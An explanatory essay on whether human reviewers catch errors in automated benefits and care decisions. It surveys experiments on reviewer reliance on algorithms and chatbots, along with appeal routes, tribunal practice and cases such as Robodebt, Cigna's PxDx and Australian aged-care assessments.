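Green proposes that an agency justify its plan in writing before adopting an algorithm. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that staff can oversee it as intended. Green would presume that the oversight doesn't work until the agency has this evidence. Developers would first run cheap experiments with members of the public, then test the system with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring its reviewers after launch.

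This would delay some useful systems, and an experiment can't fully reproduce office conditions. But it seems right to put the burden on the agency, since it ought to know whether the reviewers it relies on to prevent harm actually do so.

The argument is stronger for some steps than for others. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when the decision is due. An official who compares earnings of 190 with a payslip has an easier job. She doesn't need to be more capable than the software, because she has a document it may not have used.

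### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool shows them a score for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study the screeners. They found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners' decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

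According to a summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, screeners could also see the family's correct history in the county's data systems while the tool was miscalculating it, so they had something to check the score against. Because nobody assigned the wrong scores at random, the study is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it shows experienced staff resisting real errors in real cases, which few experiments can do.

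### Too much trust or too little?

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three later experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, which complicates the view that officials accept whatever a computer proposes.

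In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the then-recent Dutch childcare benefit scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. These experiments measured whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a person. Officials could still trust both too much, so the results don't show that civil servants are good at finding errors.

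The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would stop a tool from discriminating. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose well.

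The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes three groups of decision-makers. One group decided alone. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

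Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject even good advice.

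The discriminatory model still influenced participants. People who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and participants favoured men with the generic model. A benefits agency therefore can't assume that reviewers who often disagree with a tool are removing its bias, or that a warning will make them do so.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and participants' choices came to reflect the racial bias in simulated AI suggestions.

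*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of all trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Because those trials include ones in which the advice was right, the 9 percent figure doesn't mean that the public caught 91 percent of the errors. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training or experience may have made them less willing to accept wrong advice, but it doesn't seem to have made them more willing to accept correct advice. An agency that trains its staff to be suspicious should check whether they also start changing correct results.

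Across the experiments, people sometimes trusted software too much and sometimes too little. Their average level of trust matters less than whether they can tell the software's good results from its bad ones.

### Caseworkers with a language model

The experiment closest to benefits work suggests that reviewers often can't find errors. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. The questions drew on errors that auditors had found in real cases, and two experts verified each answer. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 percent.

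| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49 percent |
| 53 to 73 percent | 57 percent |
| 80 to 93 percent | 73 percent |
| 96 to 100 percent | 76 percent |

Better chatbots helped more, but the improvement levelled off. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot were right only 65 percent of the time, although they could have got every answer right by agreeing with it.

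To measure the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers looked at 35 questions that at least some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion. Unaided caseworkers answered 38 percent of these correctly. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 18. On the easy questions, unaided caseworkers were right 75 percent of the time. A wrong suggestion cut that accuracy by about two-thirds, evidently because many caseworkers who knew the answer followed the suggestion instead.

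These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. The gain from correct suggestions has to outweigh the loss from wrong ones:

all 35 questions: 18 ÷ (18 + 35) = 34 percent

easy questions: 50 ÷ (50 + 10) = 83 percent

A chatbot that is right half the time would therefore help on the full set of questions but do harm on the easy ones, where a correct suggestion adds only about 10 points and a wrong one subtracts about 50. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the second figure is approximate. Still, an agency should be cautious about offering suggestions on questions that its staff already answer well.

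The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimates of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not change significantly with its quality.

The researchers also asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so they could judge a suggestion only from their own knowledge. Government officials who specialise in SNAP might catch more errors than nonprofit caseworkers, who advise applicants on many programmes. Use of a tool can also change after a trial. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles.

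*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites the documents behind its answers. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, so the reviewer has to check the creditor's papers without hearing from the debtor, much as a benefits official checks a file without the applicant present. In 204 paired comparisons, people with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (about 94 percent, up from 88) and took 24 to 34 percent less time. For one category of major error, they correctly rejected the creditor's request 33 percentage points more often. Because the comparison group had no assistant at all, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the citations.

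### A tool that officials liked

Colorado has done something close to the testing that Green proposes. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the state's labour department on a language model for unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official has to send them follow-up questions. The model suggested topics and drafted questions, which the official could edit.

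The researchers tested the system on real past claims in a randomised trial, and a quality assurance team assessed the questions. Officials rated the system highly, and its questions were substantially better than those in the historical files. But officials who used it did no better and worked no faster than officials in the trial without AI help. The system may have reduced the differences between officials, which would still be useful.

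A staff survey and a comparison with old files would have led the department to conclude that the tool worked. The control group probably also did better than the old files, perhaps because its members knew that somebody would read their questions. If so, the department could have achieved part of the improvement without software.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Unlike the reviewers in these studies, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna often did not look at the cases, according to a March 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna's PxDx system compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that the insurer accepted for that diagnosis. It passed mismatches to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches. ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two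 months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

total time at 1.2 seconds: 300,000 × 1.2 ÷ 3,600 = 100 hours

total time at six minutes: 300,000 × 6 ÷ 60 = 30,000 hours

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting technology that did not use AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

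The last point is true, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay can still receive the bill. The company's description of the system also makes the doctor's role harder to defend. A doctor's approval adds nothing if the work is only a comparison of codes, and if somebody has to judge whether the patient needed the test, no doctor can do that in 1.2 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular claim, but at that speed few people can have opened a medical record. A legal test of meaningful involvement is meant to exclude this kind of approval.

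### Facts that the software did not have

In home help cases, a reviewer should see the software's inputs and result, the payslip, the assessor's notes, anything the applicant wrote herself, and a telephone number. Each figure on the screen should link to the document it came from. If "earnings: 190 a week" opens a payslip that covers a fortnight, the reviewer can see the mistake in seconds.

The Allegheny study supports this, though it did not compare screeners who had the family's history with screeners who lacked it. The default judgment study tested links to documents more directly. Gosciak and colleagues recommend that chatbots give verbatim citations from policy manuals, and are still investigating whether these make caseworkers more accurate.

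An AI summary is a poor substitute for the full file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency. Language models could follow themes through a case, but they failed to identify which casenotes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases, where a busy reviewer most wants a summary. An agency that provides summaries should test them on files where the decisive fact appears in a single note.

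### A first judgement before the score

An assessor who has seen the software suggest "level 2" may read the rest of the file as a description of somebody at level 2. To prevent this, the software can hide its suggestion until she has entered the level she expects and a sentence explaining why. If the two levels differ, she looks for the rating or fact that accounts for the difference.

Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved the decisions people made with an algorithm, and calls the approach promising. None of the studies described here tested it with benefits officials, but it takes little enough time to be worth trying. If the first judgement takes two minutes, it adds about 167 hours to the review of 5,000 cases.

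Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's is likely to work only where they know something about the question. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 22 percent of the hard SNAP questions correctly, about what they would have scored by guessing. A reviewer's first judgement on such a question would usually be wrong, and the reviewer may be reluctant to give it up after writing it down. For difficult rules, it would be better to show the reviewer the relevant passage of the policy manual before asking for a judgement.

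### Enough time for each case

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance on software. No study described here establishes how many minutes a reviewer needs for a benefits file, so an agency has to find out for itself. It could give the same files to two groups of reviewers, allow one group six minutes per file and the other twelve, and compare how many errors each group finds.

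Suppose reviewers find 50 percent of errors in six minutes and 80 percent in twelve. If the agency can pay for 1,000 hours, its reviewers examine all 5,000 flagged cases slowly and correct 960 errors. If it has only 500 hours, they can examine 2,500 cases slowly or 5,000 quickly:

slowly: 600 errors × 0.8 = 480 corrected

quickly: 1,200 errors × 0.5 = 600 corrected

With a fixed number of hours, doubling the time per case is worthwhile only if it doubles the share of errors found. This assumes all errors are equally harmful, so a slower review may still be right for decisions about care levels, where a mistake can leave somebody without help. If the law requires a person to consider every case, an agency that doubles the time per case will have to hire more staff, because it can't leave half the cases unexamined.

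The workload should also be realistic. An official who can concentrate on files for five hours a day can review 50 cases at six minutes each, so 5,000 cases will take her 100 working days. A manager who assumes she can review files for a full eight hours a day will expect her to finish in 63 days, and she will have to skim to meet that target.

Reviewers who have enough time may still not pay attention. Almost 37 percent of the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment failed a check that required them to read instructions closely. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention.

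### Authority to disagree without a penalty

The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 participants after the experiment. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when the guidelines conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and said that without feedback they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

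Accountability can help or hinder, depending on what reviewers have to account for. *Computer Says No* (2021) summarises research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and relied less on automation. But many offices ask reviewers for an explanation only when they disagree with the software, so reviewers can avoid an awkward conversation by agreeing. Supervisors could instead ask for reasons in a random 5 percent of all cases, including those where the reviewer agreed.

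The agency should also allow for the extra time a reviewer needs when she disagrees with a result. Suppose she needs six minutes to approve a result and 20 to correct one. If her target is 50 files a day, every correction puts her more than two files behind. Her diligence will count against her unless the agency measures her work in hours instead of files.

Screeners in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily stop people from disagreeing with a score. None of these studies tested what happens when an agency removes the penalties for disagreement. An agency could remove them in some offices before others and compare how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct results they change.

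### Planted errors

An agency can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the cases they review. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. The agency can't calculate this share from ordinary cases, because nobody knows about the errors that reviewers miss.

For home help, a small team would take old files whose correct results it had established, change the identifying details, put one error in each, and mix them into the normal queue. Reviewers should know that the agency does this, but not which files are planted. The team must remove the planted files before the software pays anyone or sends a letter. The team should also plant some files with results that look odd but are correct, to measure how often reviewers change a correct result.

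Suppose the agency plants 240 files, which take 24 hours to review:

| Planted file | Number | Result changed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A fortnight's wage recorded as a week's | 60 | 51 |
| A bathing rating that contradicts the assessor's notes | 60 | 30 |
| A payment calculated with the old threshold of 140 | 60 | 3 |
| An unusual but correct result | 60 | 6 |

Reviewers catch 85 percent of the wage errors, so the payslip gives them what they need to find these. They miss nearly all the threshold errors, which the agency should leave to the test cases it runs on the software. A better screen might help most with the ratings, for example by showing each one next to the note that supports it. With 60 files, the 50 percent figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, which is precise enough to show that the three kinds of error need different remedies.

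As with override rates, the results are less useful for judging individuals. A reviewer who normally finds half of all errors has about a one in six chance of finding three or fewer out of ten. If an agency disciplined her for such a result, her colleagues would learn to change anything that looked suspicious.

The Los Angeles researchers used essentially this method when they planted wrong suggestions in their test. None of the studies described here tried it as a routine check in a benefits office. It could overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. To guard against this, the agency can have an experienced official re-examine a random sample of approved files from the original documents, with as much time as she needs.

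Once an agency knows the detection rate, it also has to revise its estimate of the errors in cases its reviewers passed. In the earlier example, officials who found nine errors in 500 unflagged files would have estimated about 1,700 errors among all 95,000 unflagged cases. If they notice only half of the errors in the files they examine, the sample probably contained 18, and the estimate rises to about 3,400.

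## Providing review after the decision

When reviewers find only half of the errors in a file, the applicant is left to discover the rest after the decision. An applicant who thinks the result is wrong can ask the agency to correct its data or reconsider, take the case to a tribunal, or go to court. The route determines who decides and what that person can change.

### Four ways to change a decision

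Correcting the data is usually the quickest remedy. If the home-help file lists earnings as 290 instead of 190, a clerk can check the payslip, enter the right figure and let the software recalculate the payment as 180.

In an internal review, another officer of the same agency reconsiders the decision. The reviewer needs at least the powers of the original decision-maker, because the dispute may be about a judgement, such as whether someone who spends three nights a week at her daughter's flat still lives at home.

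A tribunal that carries out merits review is independent of the agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that Australia's tribunal makes a fresh decision on all the evidence, including evidence the agency never had. The tribunal must make the correct decision or, if the law allows more than one, the preferable one.

In judicial review, a court asks whether the agency acted lawfully. If it did not, the court typically sends the case back for the agency to decide again. The agency can then reach the same result on lawful grounds, even though the applicant won in court.

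| Route | Who decides | What they can change | Can they fix an outdated threshold of 140? | Can they fix a lawful but badly placed cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data correction | A clerk or assessor | The facts and ratings entered | No | No |
| Internal review | Another officer of the agency | The facts, the judgements and how the law applies | Yes, if she works from the Act | Only if the law allows exceptions |
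| Merits review | An independent tribunal | The whole decision, within the law | Yes | Only if the law allows exceptions |
| Judicial review | A court | Whether the decision stands | Yes, by finding it unlawful | Only if the rule itself is unlawful |

### Running the same rules again

Suppose the software still uses the old threshold and our applicant asks for a review. The officer confirms that she earns 190, enters it again and gets the same 175. The agency then writes to her that it has reviewed her payment and found it correct. Even an officer who notices the fault can't correct her payment without the power to pay an amount the software did not produce.

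A faulty scoring rule causes the same problem. If the questionnaire has no item about seizures, even a reviewer who repeats it carefully will still give the applicant level 2.

In Australia's aged care system, people could send an assessment back to the assessor from 29 June 2026 if it contained a clear input error, according to SBS News. The government later added an escalation route for complex cases in which the funding does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors using this route can change what goes into the assessment tool, but the algorithm still decides the funding. Review can therefore correct a mistaken answer, but when every answer is accurate, an assessor can change the funding only by entering a false one.

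An independent tribunal would not necessarily do better. It takes the place of the original decision-maker, so it must apply the same law. If the aged care rules allow only the class that the formula produces, the tribunal seems to have no more freedom than the assessor. It could correct a wrong answer, or software that doesn't match the rules, but only the people who make the rules could change a formula that gives everyone with dementia too little.

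According to SocialMag, the government announced another review route on 16 October 2026. It is due to open in January and may be stronger. Applicants and their advocates should find out whether the reviewer will be able to award a different class when every answer is right.

### When nobody seems to have decided

A tribunal or court usually needs a decision to review, and automation can leave doubt about whether there is one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer owed tax and a large amount of interest. The tax office sent him a computer-generated letter agreeing to accept a lump sum that it said included the interest. After he paid, the office told him that it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed interest.

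Two of the three judges on the Federal Court's appeal bench sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. An officer had entered details into a letter template without considering whether to waive the interest, so the letter was not a decision. Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the law could not keep requiring a human mental process when agencies increasingly let machines produce the outcome.

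The case concerned a faulty letter, not a system that decides claims, so it does not show that automated refusals cannot be reviewed. But an agency could use the majority's reasoning to argue that nobody made a decision when software refused a benefit. A law that treats the software's output as a named official's decision is worth having because it removes most of this doubt.

When Services Australia says that a family has received too much benefit, the Australian tax office's software can take the debt out of a parent's tax refund without checking whether she has already agreed to a repayment plan. The Administrative Review Tribunal warns in its *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (2025) that this causes hardship, because some of these parents rely on the refund for basic necessities. For example, a mother who is repaying $40 a fortnight under an agreed plan could lose the entire $1,500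 refund she needs for rent.

A parent has no obvious way to object to the deduction. In *Identifying and notifying systemic issues*, Kyrou (2026), the tribunal's president, reports that the tax office (ATO) and the social services department both deny that the deduction involves a decision the tribunal can review. The ATO's notices did not mention any way to challenge it. Kyrou thinks that ignoring a person's circumstances may be a legal error that allows the ATO to reverse the deduction. The ATO has since published instructions for requesting reconsideration, but a parent still has to find them and make the request.

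### A notice the applicant can use

An applicant with a clear right to review still needs to know what to dispute. Older Australians who appeal against their funding often don't know the reasoning behind their score, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what people should be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the Court held to mean an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand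 it. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough.

A home-help letter could do this in a few lines: "You scored 19. Level 3 starts at 20. We gave you 2 for bathing because our assessor recorded that you need someone nearby. If someone has to hold or steady you, the rating would be 3." An applicant whose son steadies her as she climbs out of the bath would know which rating to dispute and what evidence to give.

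An agency may worry that such a letter tells people which answers lead to higher benefits. Some applicants may well exaggerate, so the reviewer should ask for evidence, such as the son's account of the past week. Keeping the scoring secret would prevent some exaggeration, but it would also stop people with correct objections from making them.

Companies and agencies also object that the method is a trade secret. The Court held in C-203/22 that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't impose a blanket ban on disclosing trade secrets.

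Idaho made a similar objection in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state used a formula to set individual Medicaid budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. After it cut some budgets, the recipients' lawyers asked how the formula worked, and the state claimed this was a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from reducing budgets until it sent notices that properly explained why.

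The lawyers also obtained the formula and had experts examine it. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its past records as unusable before building the formula from the rest. In 2016 a federal judge held that the budget tool was too unreliable to satisfy constitutional due process.

No letter to an individual could have revealed this fault, because a participant might have checked every fact in her file and found them all correct. An agency therefore has to give the applicant a short explanation of her own result, and give advocates, tribunals and outside experts the full formula, the data behind it and the tests the agency carried out.

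### Time limits

A month is enough time to compare a letter with a payslip, but not to discover a fault the agency has not noticed. The agency should therefore accept late requests when it made the mistake or when its letter left out the information needed to find it.

The agency reviewing a decision also needs a deadline. At the end of 2025, the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs Australia's disability insurance scheme, had 11,955 open internal reviews, 2,366 of which had been open for 90 days or more. Aged care reviews started slowly. The department received 414 requests between 1 November 2025 and 23 January 2026 and resolved two in that time, according to a statement by the MP Anne Webster in The Mallee (2026).

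Waiting for two reviews in a row can be expensive. The Ombudsman's report gives a median of 16 weeks for tribunal cases involving Services Australia. Suppose an aged care applicant waits 90 days for an internal review and another 16 weeks for the tribunal. If she should have been in class 4 instead of class 3, she goes without about A$4,280 of care:

7,730 × (90 + 112) ÷ 365 = 4,278

Back pay cannot replace that care.

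### Help with the appeal

Most people who go to Australia's tribunal have no lawyer. Social security applicants pay no fee, though in some other areas the fee was between A$1,121 and A$3,496 in December 2024. But a free application is not enough for someone who cannot tell whether they have a case. When the government announced its response to unlawful income apportionment, National Legal Aid, which represents Australia's legal aid commissions, called funding for legal advice "essential" to welfare reviews.

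For home help, the agency could accept an objection by telephone, provide an interpreter and let a relative or advocate object on the applicant's behalf. The assessor should also be able to start a review. She has seen the applicant's home and knows whether the level of help fits, and the applicant may be too ill to write a letter.

### Payment during the dispute

Before *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York gave people a full hearing after it stopped their welfare, and repaid those who won. The US Supreme Court held that this was too late, because a person who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits, and being destitute makes it harder for her to argue her case. The Court required officials to give her their reasons and hear her in person before stopping her payments.

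The Court did not extend this to every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Disability insurance did not depend on financial need, and the Court thought medical reports gave officials a firmer basis for deciding on paper.

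On those factors, home help is closer to welfare for a recipient with little other income. Suppose 1,000 people dispute the cancellation of 200 a week, their reviews take 16 weeks, and 600 of them win:

paid to everyone during the dispute: 1,000 × 200 × 16 = 3,200,000

owed to the winners in any case: 600 × 200 × 16 = 1,920,000

extra cost: 1,280,000

The agency could try to recover the extra 1,280,000, but each person who loses an appeal would then owe 3,200, and fear of that debt will stop some people with good cases from appealing. A reasonable compromise is to recover the money only from people who gave false information. That also gives the agency a financial reason to decide appeals quickly, since halving the wait would halve the extra cost.

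Continued payment protects only people who already receive payments. A new applicant who is wrongly refused has no earlier payment to continue, so she needs either a faster review or a provisional award.

### The aged care review figures

Officials and critics both cite statistics on how many reviews change a result. Liao reports 989 requests for review since the Integrated Assessment Tool became mandatory in November 2025, and gives these outcomes for the 606 that the department had finalised by early June 2026:

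| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Sum of these categories | 541 |
| Unexplained | 65 |
| Reported total | 606 |

The missing 65 matter, because only 224 of the requests ended with a result that the department either affirmed or changed:

132 ÷ (92 + 132) = 59 percent changed

The 59 percent figure would fall to 46 percent if all 65 of the other cases were affirmed, and rise to 68 percent if all 65 were changed. Anyone quoting it should first ask the department what happened to those cases.

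The dates are uncertain as well. SBS News also reports 989 requests but dates the figure to March 2026, so the total may have been higher by June. For the whole of 2024–25, under the old system, SBS News reports 178 requests and Liao reports 170. Liao's nearly sixfold increase compares part of a year with a full one. The monthly rate was about 13 or 14 times as high as before if the 989 requests arrived in five months, and about ten times as high if they arrived in seven.

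Even with complete figures, 59 percent would not be the tool's error rate. People who ask for a review have usually seen something that looks wrong, so their results are more likely to be wrong than other people's. For example, two systems could each make 100,000 assessments, with 500 wrong in one and 20,000 wrong in the other. If 132 people with wrong results and 92 with correct ones complete a review in each system, 59 percent of reviewed results will change in both.

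A result may also change because the assessor made a mistake or the person's illness got worse after the visit, even if nothing is wrong with the algorithm. An affirmed result may only mean that the reviewer applied the same formula to the same answers. If the formula undervalues dementia, its mistakes will appear among the 92 affirmed cases.

The 215 withdrawals are the hardest to interpret. Some may have happened because an assessor had already corrected the problem, and others because the person was exhausted or had died. The agency should record the reason for each withdrawal so that it doesn't count people who gave up together with people who got what they asked for.

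### The tribunal rulings against Robodebt

Reviews can reveal a systematic error long before anybody measures it, but the agency has to act on them to correct it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged tax data did not prove that a person owed a debt under Robodebt. The department did not appeal, and it continued to use averaging.

This was possible because a tribunal's ruling settles only the case before it. Carney's rulings came from the tribunal's first tier, which did not publish its decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear of them. An appeal would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme. The department instead accepted each ruling against it, gave up only the debt in that case, and kept using the method.

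The Ombudsman's report quotes the Robodebt royal commission's finding that the two departments involved had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions, identifying legal principles or raising important cases with senior officers. It also quotes the Federal Court's statement that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal rulings or appealing so that a court could settle the question.

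In its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review*, Services Australia now promises a legal review of every decision that the tribunal changes. This closes part of the gap, but if the agency settles 30 of its 40 weakest cases before a hearing, the tribunal can change at most ten of those 40 decisions. The Ombudsman found that agencies were missing lessons from settled cases in particular, and recommended giving senior executives quarterly reports that include settlement and withdrawal rates.

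The tribunal's president can now also notify ministers and agencies of a systemic issue. They then have three months to tell the Administrative Review Council, which advises on administrative law, what they are doing about it. Kyrou had issued two notices by July 2026. The notice about tax refunds began when a registry staff member noticed the same hardship in case after case. The tribunal finalises over 65,000 cases each year, so staff could miss many patterns.

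The other notice concerned what an agency should do when it believes a tribunal has misread the law. In August 2024 the tribunal interpreted the law on income apportionment in a way that cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating old debts. The department kept using its own interpretation while waiting for an appeal. The Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position* says agencies cannot ignore such a ruling, though they can appeal or ask for a stay, which suspends it.

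The High Court later upheld the department's interpretation, so an agency that immediately recalculated every debt by the tribunal's method would have had to do the work twice. The sensible course is to appeal quickly and stop collecting similar debts in the meantime, but the department that ran Robodebt did neither.

### Correcting everyone's case

An agency can look for patterns itself if it records which rule, data source or question led to each changed result, including results it changes by correcting data or settling. Suppose 60 home-help reviews succeed in three months, and 14 of them are for people whose employers pay them fortnightly. Only 5 percent of recipients are paid this way, so the agency would expect about three by chance.

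Somebody reads the 14 files and finds that the software counts two weeks' wages in the week of the payday. A person who earns 190 in each week receives 285 a fortnight instead of 360. The agency then searches its records and finds 800 people who have lost 75 a fortnight for a year:

repaying the 14 who asked: 14 × 75 × 26 = 27,300

repaying all 800: 800 × 75 × 26 = 1,560,000

The agency owes the difference to 786 people who never complained. It should reopen their cases without waiting for requests, because it now knows more about the mistake than they do. It should send each person a letter showing the old and new calculations, and give them the right to dispute the new one.

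The law has to let agencies correct wrong decisions after the appeal deadline. Section 44 of Germany's Social Code Book X requires authorities to withdraw a decision that wrongly denied someone a social benefit, even after that deadline, and generally to pay up to four years of arrears. Where no such power exists, the agency needs one before it starts using the software. Otherwise, when someone misses the deadline, the agency can keep money it knows it owes them.

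Officials should also agree in advance how they will compensate people. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds employment provider oversight ineffective and remediation unfair* reports that the Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled people's income support, and that the Ombudsman found their approach to remedying this neither fair nor reasonable.

### Can appeals replace review before the decision?

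The case for relying on appeals is that applicants know things about their lives that aren't in their files. Their objections direct staff to cases where someone has reason to suspect a mistake, without delaying everyone else's decision. On this view, few appeals would suggest that most decisions are right. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) reports that the Australian government cites the low review rate as evidence that its aged care system works well, while others in the sector think older people find the review process too unfamiliar and difficult.

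There were at most 178 requests in 2024–25, or fewer than one for every 1,000 assessments that year, based on the department's total reported in EconoTimes.

Requests have risen sharply since then, but if errors are common, requests could still correct only a small share of them. At the 2024–25 pace, assessors would complete about 83,000 assessments in five months, and 989 requests would be about 1.2 percent of them. Nobody knows how many results are wrong. If 5 percent were, 4,150 people would have the wrong result. Even if all 989 requests came from those people and all succeeded, 3,161 would still have the wrong care. If reviewers examined every result before the decision and caught only half of the errors, 2,075 people would have the wrong care.

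Income apportionment is further evidence against assuming that people who don't appeal a decision agree with it. Services Australia unlawfully apportioned people's earnings from about 2003 to December 2020, according to Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report*. People could challenge their debts throughout that period, but many debts were too small to justify a months-long appeal, even for someone who suspected a mistake.

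Appeals can provide most of the human review needed for a payment like the 180 if the letter shows the earnings and the rule, payment continues during the dispute, and the agency tests its software and corrects every affected case when it finds a fault. Appeals are a poor substitute for checking the care level, because the people who need the most help may be the least able to appeal. Someone with the power to change the level should review it before the letter goes out.
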